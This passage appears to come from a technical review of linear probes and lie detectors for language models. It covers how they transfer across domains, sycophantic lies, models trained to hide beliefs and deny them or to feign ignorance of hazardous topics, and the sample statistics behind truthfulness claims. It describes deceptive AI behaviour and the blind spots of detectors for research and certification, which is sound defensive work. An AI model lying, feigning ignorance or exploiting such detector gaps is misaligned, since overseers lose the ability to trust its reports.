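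These averages are for the best of five layers, so they slightly overstate the classifier's accuracy. Most of the statements also followed templates, which made the topics more alike than real subjects would be. When Azaria and Mitchell tested the classifier on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7B had generated, its accuracy was at most 64%, or 71% after they adjusted the cutoff using some of those sentences.

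Marks and Tegmark used simpler statements and larger models. In Llama 2 13B, the activations separated true from false in opposite directions for "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", but in the 70B model the direction was the same for both. Marks and Tegmark suggest that larger models develop a more abstract representation of truth that applies to more kinds of statement.

They also have evidence that the model uses this information. They gave Llama 2 13B the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, then replaced some of its activations with those from the same sentence about Toronto. This pushed the model towards labelling the statement true.

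Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, offer one explanation of how such a signal could arise. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, so a model that keeps track of truth can predict later words better. They trained a very small model on text with this property, and it first memorised individual facts, then learned to separate true statements from false ones.

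### How the word "not" can reverse a probe

When Levinstein and Herrmann repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment with negated statements, accuracy fell by about 20%, according to *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025).

One reason, Marks and Tegmark suggest, is that true statements about cities tend to pair closely associated words, such as "Paris" and "France". Adding "not" reverses this, so that the false statements tend to pair them. In Llama 2 70B, the correlation between a statement's probability and its truth was 0.85 for plain city statements and −0.63 for negated ones.

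To see how this can mislead a probe, suppose the activations contain just two numbers, one for truth with a strength of 1 and one for association with a strength of 2. A difference-of-averages probe trained on the plain statements would give association twice as much weight as truth.

| Statement | Truth | Association | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | −2 | −5 |
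| Paris is not in Japan | 1 | −2 | −3 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | 2 | 3 |

The probe classifies all plain statements correctly and all negated ones incorrectly. In general, if truth has strength *g* and association has strength *a*, a true negated statement scores *g*² − *a*², so the probe works on negations only if truth is the stronger signal. Training on both kinds of statement fixes this in the example, because the association cancels out when the true statements are averaged.

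Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed a fix like this in *Truth is Universal* (2024). They separated a general truth direction, which works for statements with or without "not", from a second direction that reverses when a statement contains "not".

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, then measured both directions at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general one about 10%. Between layers 4 and 10, a probe trained on plain city statements got almost all negated ones wrong. By layer 12, the two directions explained about 33% each, and in later layers the general direction dominated and the probe worked on negations too. The formula above implies this pattern. *Truth is Universal* examined layer 12, so Poulis and colleagues conclude that its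 two directions describe a passing stage in the model's processing.

Bao and colleagues instead attribute the failure on negations to weak models. They trained probes on plain statements and tested them on negated ones in six topics. The probes did better than chance in none of the topics for Llama 2 7B, four for Llama 3.1 8B and all six for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. This is a weak test, since an AUROC of 0.51 would pass. They probed Llama 3.1 8B at layer 12, where the two directions are about equally strong in Poulis and colleagues' version of the model. A later layer might have given a better result.

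### Harder statements and added instructions

Poulis and colleagues also varied how many steps it takes to check a statement. Some were simple claims about cities. Others required counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by a list of five. A third group consisted of equations with one, two or three operations.

At layer 25, a probe trained on one-operation equations had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple city statements, including negated ones. A probe trained on two-operation equations scored below 0.65 on three-operation equations. In this case, probes transferred better from arithmetic to geography than to equations with one more operation.

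A similar problem arose with counting. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82 on them. The model therefore represented some information about truth in the longer lists that the first probe didn't detect. Longer lists also make longer statements, so difficulty may not be the only cause of the first probe's low score.

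The results changed again when the researchers added an instruction, putting "Is the following correct?" before a statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the truth direction with the instruction was almost at right angles to the one without it. In Llama, such instructions helped probes carry over from arithmetic to simple facts, raising the average AUROC of the one-operation probe from 0.96 to 1.0. In Google's Gemma models, they mainly helped probes trained on counting. A probe trained on bare statements may therefore need new tests before anyone uses it in a chatbot, where instructions surround every question.

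### From simple statements to questions and documents

Bao and colleagues trained probes on simple statements and tested them on question-answer pairs. The tests included MMLU, with 50 questions from each of its 57 subjects, and TriviaQA, for which Llama 3.1 8B wrote the answers itself. The probes carried over to both. On MMLU, they generally ranked answers better than probes trained on MMLU questions, perhaps because simple statements give a cleaner signal.

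The researchers then used a probe to filter the model's trivia answers, of which 55% were right. The probe accepted 80% of them, and 64% of the accepted answers were right. Out of every 100 answers, it rejected about 16 of the 45 wrong ones and 4 of the 55 right ones. The filter was useful, but it still accepted nearly two thirds of the wrong answers.

The same probes also carried over to a different task, judging whether answers and news summaries were faithful to a supplied text.

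In *Grounding Probes* (2026), probes trained to detect claims that a supplied document didn't support also carried over to a question-answering dataset from another source, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.94. Each probe worked with only one model's activations, so a developer who changes models has to train a new one.

### Changing the specialty, the style and the exam

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) comes closest to changing only the subject. It uses 500 questions from MedQA, a set in the style of the US medical licensing exam, each paired with a right and a wrong answer. Four models with 2 billion to 8 billion parameters judged whether each answer was correct while probes read their activations.

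Probes trained and tested on MedQA's original style had an average AUROC of 0.78. The researchers then changed one thing at a time:

| Change between training and testing | Average loss of AUROC |
|---|---|
| Seven medical specialties to eight others | 0.03 |
| Textbook style to patients' language, clinical notes or slang | 0.10 |
| MedQA to medical questions from MMLU | 0.12 |
| MedQA to MedMCQA, from Indian entrance exams | 0.21 |

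On MedMCQA, the probes' AUROC was only 0.52 to 0.60. Rewriting 100 of its questions in MedQA's format left the AUROC at 0.56. Mishra and colleagues conclude by elimination that the low scores probably come from how the exam's writers wrote the wrong answers, but they didn't test this.

The loss from changing specialty looks small, but the estimate is imprecise because the researchers measured it against a held-out set of only about 35 questions in each of five random splits. The loss from changing style ranged from 0.08 to 0.16 depending on how they chose the layer, so it may be no smaller than the loss on MMLU. The drop on MedMCQA is larger than either and occurred in all four models.

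A hospital could reasonably hope that a probe trained on heart disease questions would work on kidney disease questions from the same exam. It would have much less reason to trust the probe on questions its own doctors write. On 84 real questions from patients, the probes scored 0.70 and 0.68 with the two largest models but only 0.61 and 0.54 with the others.

A cutoff carries over less well than the ranking of answers. For one model, the best cutoff moved from 0.04 to 1.00 between writing styles. The scores are also poor as probabilities, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.34.

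### Judging the model's own answers

Results are worse for probes that judge a model's own answers. Orgad and colleagues trained such probes on ten datasets, including trivia, mathematics, common-sense reasoning and film reviews, and tested each on the other nine. Most AUROC scores were above 0.5, but the researchers counted a reversed probe as a success, turning a score of 0.3 into 0.7, so no score could fall below 0.5.

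They then compared the probes with a method that needs no training. It scores each answer by the certainty of its least certain token, judged by the model's own output. Probes trained on other datasets rarely did better than this method. The main exceptions were pairs of tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions.

Azizian and colleagues found similar clusters with seven datasets and three models (Qwen 2.5 7B, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B). Probes carried over among three sets of general factual questions (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA), but carried over poorly to or from biology questions and two sets of mathematics problems. The failure in biology is more relevant here because those questions are also factual. However, they come from a different dataset, and Mishra and colleagues' results show that a change of dataset alone can make a probe fail.

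To see why some probes carried over, Azizian and colleagues compared their directions using cosine similarity:

$$\cos(\theta_1,\theta_2)=\frac{\theta_1\cdot\theta_2}{\lVert\theta_1\rVert\,\lVert\theta_2\rVert}$$

Similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Most pairs were below 0.5, but the pair of TriviaQA and Natural Questions was above 0.7. Across pairs, similarity correlated at 0.59 with how well the probes carried over, so it accounted for about 35% of the variation.

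A cosine below 0.5 doesn't establish that the directions are nearly orthogonal (at right angles), which is how Azizian and colleagues describe them. Two random directions in the 3,584-dimensional space of Qwen's activations would usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. A cosine of 0.3 would therefore suggest that two probes share something, though too little for one to replace the other.

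More varied training data didn't solve the problem. Probes trained on six of the datasets did substantially worse on the seventh than probes trained on it directly. A more complex probe, with 16 small networks and a mechanism for choosing among them, didn't solve the problem either. But when the researchers trained a single linear probe on all seven datasets, it did nearly as well as the specialised ones. So one direction can serve several tasks if the training data covers them. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that models have both general and specialised truth directions.

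### Hallucination neurons in six domains

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested probes that predict wrong answers from the activity of only a few of a model's neurons. They trained a probe in each of six domains and tested it in all six, using five models with 3 billion to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the average AUROC, with the training domain on the left.

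| | General | Law | Finance | Science | Morality | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Law | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Finance | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Science | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Morality | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Code | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

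The average was 0.78 within a domain and 0.56 across domains. Code lowers both averages because the probes barely worked on code, even when trained on it. Without code, the averages are 0.82 and 0.59, so the gap is slightly larger.

Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different kinds of knowledge involve different hallucination neurons. But their domains also differ in task type. The general task is to answer factual questions, the finance task is to classify the sentiment of a sentence, and the code task is to find security flaws. Transfer was best between law and science, which they attribute to structured reasoning. Both subjects were also tested with multiple-choice questions, so the shared format could explain the result equally well.

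Some probes did worse than chance in a new domain. With one model, a probe trained on code had an AUROC of 0.21 on moral questions. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that the same neurons might play opposite roles in the two domains. A simpler possibility is that the probe had learned to detect "yes", and the model's wrong answers were mostly "yes" in one test and mostly "no" in the other. Some test sets were also small, with as few as 26 examples.

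The neurons don't seem to cause the errors by themselves. When Vaddi and Vaddi switched them off, the hallucination rate within a domain changed by only about 0.2 percentage points.

### What transferred to what

The results below are AUROCs unless the table gives another measure.

| Probe judges | Trained on | Tested on | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied statements | Five topics | A sixth topic | 71% and 83% accuracy with two models | Azaria and Mitchell |
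| Supplied statements | Plain city facts | Negated city facts | Reversed in early layers, good in middle layers | Poulis and colleagues |
| Supplied statements | One-operation equations | Simple city facts | 0.96 | Poulis and colleagues |
| Supplied statements | Counting in lists of two cities | Counting in lists of five | 0.57, against 0.82 when trained on lists of five | Poulis and colleagues |
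| Supplied answers | Seven medical specialties | Eight others | Loss of 0.03 | Mishra and colleagues |
| Supplied answers | MedQA | MedMCQA | Loss of 0.21 | Mishra and colleagues |
| Support in a document | One set of documents | Questions from another source | 0.84 to 0.94 | *Grounding Probes* |
| Model's trivia answers | Simple statements | TriviaQA | Accuracy of accepted answers 64%, against 55% for all | Bao and colleagues |
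| Model's own answers | One of ten datasets | The other nine | Rarely better than the model's output probabilities | Orgad and colleagues |
| Model's own answers | General factual questions | Other general factual questions | Carried over | Azizian and colleagues |
| Model's own answers | General factual questions | Biology or mathematics | Mostly failed | Azizian and colleagues |
| Model's own answers | One of six domains | The other five | 0.56, against 0.78 within a domain | Vaddi and Vaddi |

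## Why do probe studies disagree, and can probes support a certificate?

Probe studies disagree largely because a model contains many directions that separate true from false. Some work in many subjects and some in only one, and a probe may find any mixture of them. Researchers also differ on what counts as a lie. A probe can add to a certificate by flagging answers that the model represents as false. It can't show that those answers are the only false ones, or that the probe would work in a subject where it hasn't been tested.

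### General and specific truth directions

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* proposes that a model contains both general and domain-specific truth directions. A probe trained on one subject may rely mostly on a specific direction and fail on other subjects, even though the model also has a general direction.

The researchers tested this mainly on Llama 3.3 70B, with five types of truth:

| Type | True or right | False or wrong |
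|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes | Humans have 24 pairs |
| Logical | If a = b and b = c, then a = c | If a = b and b = c, then a never equals c |
| Fictional | Captain America is Steve Rogers | Captain America is Tony Stark |
| Ethical | Telling a jury the correct information is not wrong | Telling a jury the correct information is wrong |

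They also built two sets of lies. For the sycophantic set, the model first answered a science or mathematics question on its own, then saw the question again with a biography of an expert who favoured a particular answer. If the model switched from its own answer to the expert's, the researchers counted the new answer as a lie. For the expectation-inverted set, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. False statements were then what the user had asked for, so the researchers labelled the true statements as lies.

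Probes trained on any one of the five types of truth worked well on the others. For example, a probe trained on definitional truth had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical truth. These probes scored only about 0.55 on the two sets of lies, where chance is 0.5. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted set scored about 0.28 on the five types, well below chance. But one probe trained on all the sets together did about as well on each as the best specialised probe.

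The score of 0.28 partly reflects the labels. Reversing that probe would give 0.72, so it had learned something about literal truth, with the sign flipped. Because of the same labels, a probe that tracked only whether statements are true would rank the expectation-inverted set backwards. The joint probe ranks it correctly, so it must also use something else, such as whether a statement goes against what the user asked for.

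*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) labels such cases the opposite way. If a model playing a flat-earther says that the Earth is flat, the paper counts the statement as a lie, because the model says otherwise when it isn't playing a role. The same probe can therefore meet one definition and fail the other, even if the model's representations are the same. The second definition is more useful for a hospital, since a false statement can harm a patient no matter who asked for it.

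### Why a failed transfer doesn't rule out a general direction

A probe learns whatever feature separates its training examples, and often several features separate them equally well. For example, Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 2 9B to play a game in which it tells an ally a secret value, 0 or 1, and tells a rival the opposite. With an ally, the true value always matches the answer the model is supposed to give, so a probe trained on those conversations could be learning either.

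On conversations with the rival, that probe had an AUROC of 0.006, but a probe trained on conversations with both had an AUROC of 1.0 on the same activations. The second probe had about twice as many examples, and the prompt stated the secret value, so the probe may only have read a stored copy. Even so, the activations contained the information and the first probe failed to use it correctly, so its low score does not show that the model had stopped representing the truth.

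Von Klinski and colleagues found a similar problem in eight probes from earlier research. In one test, they asked a model for 7 + 6 and told it to answer in square brackets, then compared the right answer in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets. All but one of the probes scored below chance, and most scored below 0.2. These probes were apparently detecting whether the model had followed instructions, which usually goes along with being truthful.

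The researchers then trained a probe on simple facts, including some cases in which the instructions called for the wrong answer. It scored 1.0 on the bracket test, as expected, because they had designed its training data to remove this confusion. Its results on role-play are better evidence. In all three models tested, it had an AUROC of at least 0.90 on falsehoods told by characters such as flat-earthers and medieval physicians, neither of which appeared in its training data.

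The choice of layer adds to the disagreement. Poulis and colleagues found that probes could separate true from false statements about simple facts in early and middle layers, but could separate true from false arithmetic statements only in much later ones. A study that uses a single layer may therefore favour one subject over another. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* used the layer where probes transferred best among its own truth types, which may make that transfer look slightly better than it would at a layer chosen in advance.

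### A better way to compare two probes

Azizian and colleagues took low cosine similarity between probes as evidence that each task has its own truth direction. Ordinary cosine similarity treats every dimension of the activations equally, but activations vary a lot along some dimensions and hardly at all along most others. A probe's weights on the dimensions that barely vary have almost no effect on its scores. Two probes can therefore point in very different directions and still rank texts in nearly the same order.

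The Mahalanobis cosine similarity corrects for this:

$$\cos_\Sigma(\theta_1,\theta_2)=\frac{\theta_1^\top\Sigma\,\theta_2}{\sqrt{\theta_1^\top\Sigma\,\theta_1}\,\sqrt{\theta_2^\top\Sigma\,\theta_2}}$$

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test-data activations, which records how much each dimension varies and which dimensions vary together. The result equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data.

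Suppose two probes in a two-dimensional space have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they seem nearly opposite. If the dimensions are uncorrelated and have variances of 100 and 1, the weighted cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83. The probes mostly agree because almost all the variation is in the first dimension, where their weights match.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* compared each probe with one trained on the target data. Their weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred to that data (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

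Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, show why the fit is so close. Let *s* be the gap between a probe's average scores for true and false texts, divided by the standard deviation of the scores within each group. If there are as many true texts as false ones, the scores in each group follow a bell curve and the probe trained on the target data separates the groups very well, then

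$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt2}\right),\qquad \cos_\Sigma\approx\frac{s}{\sqrt{4+s^2}}$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| *s* | AUROC | Weighted cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

Both measures rise with *s* and level off in a similar way, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line. Ying and colleagues found an R² of at least 0.93 in every setting they tried, including tasks unrelated to truth, such as classifying gender. The ordinary cosine's R² fell as low as 0.06.

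This helps explain past results but can't forecast new ones, because the calculation requires a probe trained on labelled examples from the new subject. A tester who has those examples can measure the AUROC directly.

### Erasing truth directions and steering with them

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* shows that both general and domain-specific directions exist by removing directions from the activations one at a time. The paper trains a probe on all the sets, erases its direction, trains another on what remains, and repeats this several times. The first direction's accuracy ranges from 85% on the logical statements to 100% on the insider-trading examples, and the next few directions also work across subjects. After these general directions are erased, most probes trained on a single set still do well on that set but are close to chance on the others.

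In a second experiment, they erased everything that a linear probe could use to recognise one type of truth. New probes for the other types still worked perfectly on their own type but carried over to only some of the others, and which ones failed depended on what the researchers had erased. Some directions therefore seem to be shared by several types of truth but not all.

Some of the specific directions may not represent truth. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the statements for four of the five types, so a probe could have learned a stylistic pattern in the false ones. The researchers acknowledge this risk.

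They also tested whether the directions affect what a model answers. They shifted the activations of Llama 3.1 8B along one direction at a time and compared the probabilities of a right and a wrong answer to each of 1,024 factual questions. Specific directions raised the ratio of right to wrong by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered it by about 7%. These effects are small, and factual questions favour directions learned from facts. The direction specific to sycophancy lowered the ratio even more than the general one did.

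A direction can therefore help detect truth in many subjects without causing the model to answer truthfully in them. A general probe is weak evidence of a shared cause, so a developer who finds one can't assume that strengthening its signal would improve answers in every subject.

### Sycophancy before and after post-training

Post-training, which turns a model that predicts text into a chatbot, seems to make the model represent sycophantic lies less like other falsehoods. Probes trained on four of the truth types (all but the ethical one) had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The researchers suggest this may help explain why chatbots flatter users more than base models do. In two Qwen models, the change appeared only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more heavily.

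*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) found a closer link between sycophancy and other falsehoods. It studied attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between tokens, in twelve models. In the typical model, about two thirds of the heads most active in judging false statements were also among the most active when a user held a false belief. Switching off the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%, while accuracy in judging facts stayed at about 70%. Probes trained on sycophancy prompts recognised false statements with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models, but only 0.61 in a fourth.

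Pandey attributes the earlier failures to probes that pick up features specific to one task. Another likely reason is that the earlier probes read the reply to detect whether the model had given in to the user, whereas Pandey's used activations from before the reply to detect whether the user was wrong. A model may represent the user's error much as it represents any false statement, but represent giving in differently.

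### How far this answers Azizian and colleagues

The spectrum hypothesis weakens one of Azizian and colleagues' arguments, because a low ordinary cosine doesn't show that two probes have nothing useful in common. But their main result, that probes trained on six tasks did much worse on a seventh, doesn't depend on the cosine. They also used labelled examples from the seventh task to find the best combination of the other six tasks' probe directions. The combined probe still did worse than one trained directly on the seventh task.

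The joint probe in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* was trained on examples from every set it was tested on, and so was the one probe that worked on all seven of Azizian and colleagues' tasks. The two studies' results are therefore more consistent than their titles suggest. Only Azizian and colleagues tested a broadly trained probe on a task left out of its training.

Training probes on more varied data might help. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024), which the spectrum study cites, reports that probes trained on more than 40 datasets generalized well to new tasks. Azizian and colleagues' probes also had a harder task because they classified the model's own answers. If a model represents its wrong answer as true, a probe may have no sign of falsehood to detect.

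### The case for using probes in certification

A probe can check every answer a model gives in use, whereas a benchmark covers only questions with known answers. Probing takes almost no extra compute because the model has already computed the activations. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, note that a linear probe needs only one weighted sum per response.

A probe may also catch lies that nobody could recognise from the text. In one test by Al Zami and colleagues, models replied "I do not know the answer" to questions about hazardous subjects. Some of these replies were honest, and others were lies because the model had shown elsewhere that it knew the answer. The team built a direction from questions that the model could answer and questions that nobody could answer. This direction separated the lies from the identically worded honest replies in two of four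 models, and narrowly in a third.

In the UK AI Security Institute paper *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope, which they consider plausible, is that a detector helps auditors as one tool among many. The strong hope is that a detector can support a claim such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has a certain goal". They conclude that current methods are far from supporting such claims.

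### What a probe can't certify

Even a perfect lie detector would miss sincere mistakes, such as a wrong drug dose that the model had learned. It would support a claim that the model is honest, but a claim that it is truthful would still require checking its answers against known correct ones.

A certificate would also need a cutoff above which an answer counts as suspect, and a good AUROC doesn't provide one. Cooney and colleagues trained versions of two Qwen models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and to deny it when asked. A standard probe's AUROC was 0.91 on lies requested by a prompt but 0.75 on lies from these trained models. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, fell from 0.85 to 0.52, barely better than guessing. The probe still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, but its cutoff,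 set on ordinary requests, was in the wrong place.

Small details of the cutoff matter too. When Cooney and colleagues repeated a well-known 2025 experiment, they found that its code set the cutoff differently from the published description. Correcting this lowered the share of role-play lies caught from 96% to 73%.

Cautious cutoffs can make probes accept fewer wrong answers, but the probes then accept fewer right answers too. Azizian and colleagues wanted their probes to accept at most 30% of wrong answers on a task left out of training. With the default cutoff, the probes accepted 34% on average, and 69% or more in the worst fifth of cases. Their most cautious method reduced the average to 9%, but it also reduced the share of right answers accepted from 52% to 24%.

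Al Zami and colleagues compared six detectors. Even with cutoffs set on each dataset's own honest answers, none caught more than 47% of lies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest answers. If a hospital's model lied in one of every 1,000 answers, a detector with those rates would flag 47 of the 100 lies in 100,000 answers, along with about 1,000 honest answers. Reviewing about 1% of answers to find nearly half of the lies might be worthwhile. But the other 53 lies would pass, so an answer that passed would still be about half as likely to be a lie as an unchecked one.

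The hardest claim to support is that a probe will work in a subject where nobody has tested it. On Gemma 4 31B, one earlier probe that von Klinski and colleagues examined passed all three of their tests for known confusions almost perfectly. But it scored 0.17 when true and false answers both followed a role-play prompt, so something the researchers hadn't thought of must have caused the errors.

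More testing reduces this risk, but Cooney and colleagues describe a difficulty. To test a lie detector, researchers need statements they know to be lies, so they must first establish what the model believes. That is itself a kind of lie detection, so the tests can include only lies that some method can already expose. A certificate based on those tests would not cover lies that no current method can expose.

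## How many test questions does a truthfulness claim need within one domain?

To claim with 95% confidence that a model answers fewer than 1% of a domain's questions falsely, a tester needs at least 299 answers with no errors. For a limit of 0.1%, the tester needs at least 2,995. Both figures assume perfect grading and independent questions that resemble the ones users will ask. Real tests rarely meet all these conditions, so they usually need more questions, sometimes many more.

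### When the test finds no errors

If a model's true error rate is *p*, its chance of answering *n* independent questions without an error is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A model with an error rate of 1% has a 37% chance of getting through 100 questions this way, so a clean result on 100 questions is weak evidence that its rate is lower. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a clean result would have a chance of exactly 5%:

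$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 100 questions, the rule gives 3%, and the exact bound is 2.95%.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to tests for harmful output. The arithmetic is the same for false answers. The table gives the chance that a model with a given error rate produces no errors.

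| True error rate | 250 questions | 520 questions | 2,100 questions | 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

A benchmark with 520 questions is large enough to rule out an error rate of 1% but not one of 0.1%. A hospital that wants fewer than one wrong dose in 10,000 answers would need 29,956 test answers without an error.

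If the claim is about answers rather than questions, abstentions don't count towards these totals. ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63% of the Arctic questions, so getting 299 answers from it would take about 808 similar questions.

A confidence of 95% also isn't a 95% probability that the model meets the limit. Suppose a tester thinks a model's error rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. The chance of 299 correct answers in a row is 5% if the rate is 1% and 22% if it is 0.5%, so a run that long makes the odds in favour of the lower rate about 4.5 to 1. Kaur calculates that odds of 10 to 1 would take 458 correct answers in a row.

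### When it finds a few

Good models often fail a test that allows no errors. A longer test can allow a few errors and still support the claim that the error rate is below 1%:

| Errors allowed | Questions needed | Chance that a model with a 0.5% error rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 57% |

The tester has to choose the number of questions in advance. Someone who adds questions after each error until the result looks good enough will approve bad models more than 5% of the time.

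Instead of a pass or fail, a tester can report a range of plausible error rates. The Clopper-Pearson interval for *k* errors in *n* questions runs from *p*<sub>L</sub> to *p*<sub>U</sub>, where

$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p_L^{\,i}(1-p_L)^{n-i}=0.025,\qquad \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{n-i}=0.025$$

The lower limit is the error rate at which the chance of *k* or more errors is 2.5%, and the upper limit is the rate at which the chance of *k* or fewer errors is 2.5%. For 5 errors in 1,000 questions, the interval is about 0.16% to 1.16%, so the true rate could still be above 1%.

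A more common formula uses a normal approximation: the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here gives 0.06% to 0.94%. A tester who used it would wrongly conclude that the result supports a claim that the error rate is below 1%. If the test found no errors, the formula would give an interval of zero width, as if the model were certain never to err.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such formulas on simulated results. With 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is 0.21% to 1.17% in this example. Clopper-Pearson intervals, which they consider too wide, contain the true rate at least 95% of the time whatever that rate is, and this is a good reason to prefer them for a safety claim.

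*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses this interval to sort results into three groups. With an error limit of 1%, a model meets the limit if the whole interval is at or below 1%, and exceeds it if the whole interval is above 1%. Otherwise the result is undetermined. Five errors in 1,000 questions give an undetermined result. Twenty errors give an interval of about 1.2% to 3.1%, so the model exceeds the limit.

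### Related questions and repeated answers

Test writers often take several questions from one document, and a model that misreads the document may get all of them wrong. The design effect, used earlier for families of models, therefore applies here too. If a test has 1,000 questions, ten from each of 100 documents, and results on the same document have a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The test then gives about as precise an estimate as 1,000/2.8 ≈ 357 independent questions would.

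If the model made no errors, the rule of three would give an upper bound on its error rate of 0.3% for 1,000 independent questions and 0.84% for 357. Kaur warns that 0.84% is only a rough guide, because the design effect corrects a variance, not the probability of seeing no errors. A beta-binomial model, which lets the error rate vary between documents, gives a bound of about 0.56% in this example, still nearly twice the bound for 1,000 independent questions.

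Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors for Anthropic models with and without allowing for related questions. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, allowing for them made the standard error 3.05 times as large. The design effect is the square of that ratio, so DROP's questions gave only as much information as about a ninth as many independent questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was 1.10. Bowyer and colleagues found that Miller's correction gives intervals that are too narrow when there are few questions, and that a Bayesian model of the clusters works better.

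Repeated answers to the same question are the most closely related results. A model's answers usually involve some randomness, so repeating a question shows how consistently the model gets it right, but not how it does on other questions. In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, asking every question twice cuts the variance of the score by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. A tester who asks 299 questions ten times each has 2,990 answers but can't use them to claim an error rate below 0.1%.

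Repeating prompts can also make a result ambiguous. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The model answered each prompt five times, but the report doesn't give the number of such responses among the 1,640. Readers can estimate the share of prompts that lead to such a response, at 0.3% to 3.1%, but not the share of responses, which is what matters to users.

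### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

Most large tests use a model as the judge, and even a small rate of false alarms can swamp a low error rate. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are false, and the judge flags 80% of the false answers and 2% of the true ones. The reported error rate is

$$0.80\times0.01+0.02\times0.99=0.0278$$

or about 2.8%, and 71% of the flagged answers are actually true. The same judge would report 2% for a model that made no errors at all. It would report 41% for a model that was wrong half the time, so it makes truthful models look worse and untruthful ones look better.

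More questions won't fix this, but human graders can. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. People grade a sample of the answers, and the tester compares their grades with the judge's to estimate *s*, the share of false answers that the judge flags, and *f*, the share of true answers that it flags. If *r* is the reported rate, the corrected error rate is

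$$e=\frac{r-f}{s-f}=\frac{0.0278-0.02}{0.80-0.02}=0.01$$

When errors are rare, the corrected rate depends heavily on *f*. If the estimate of *f* from the human-checked sample had been 2.5% instead of 2%, the corrected rate would be 0.4%, and if it had been 1.5%, the corrected rate would be 1.6%.

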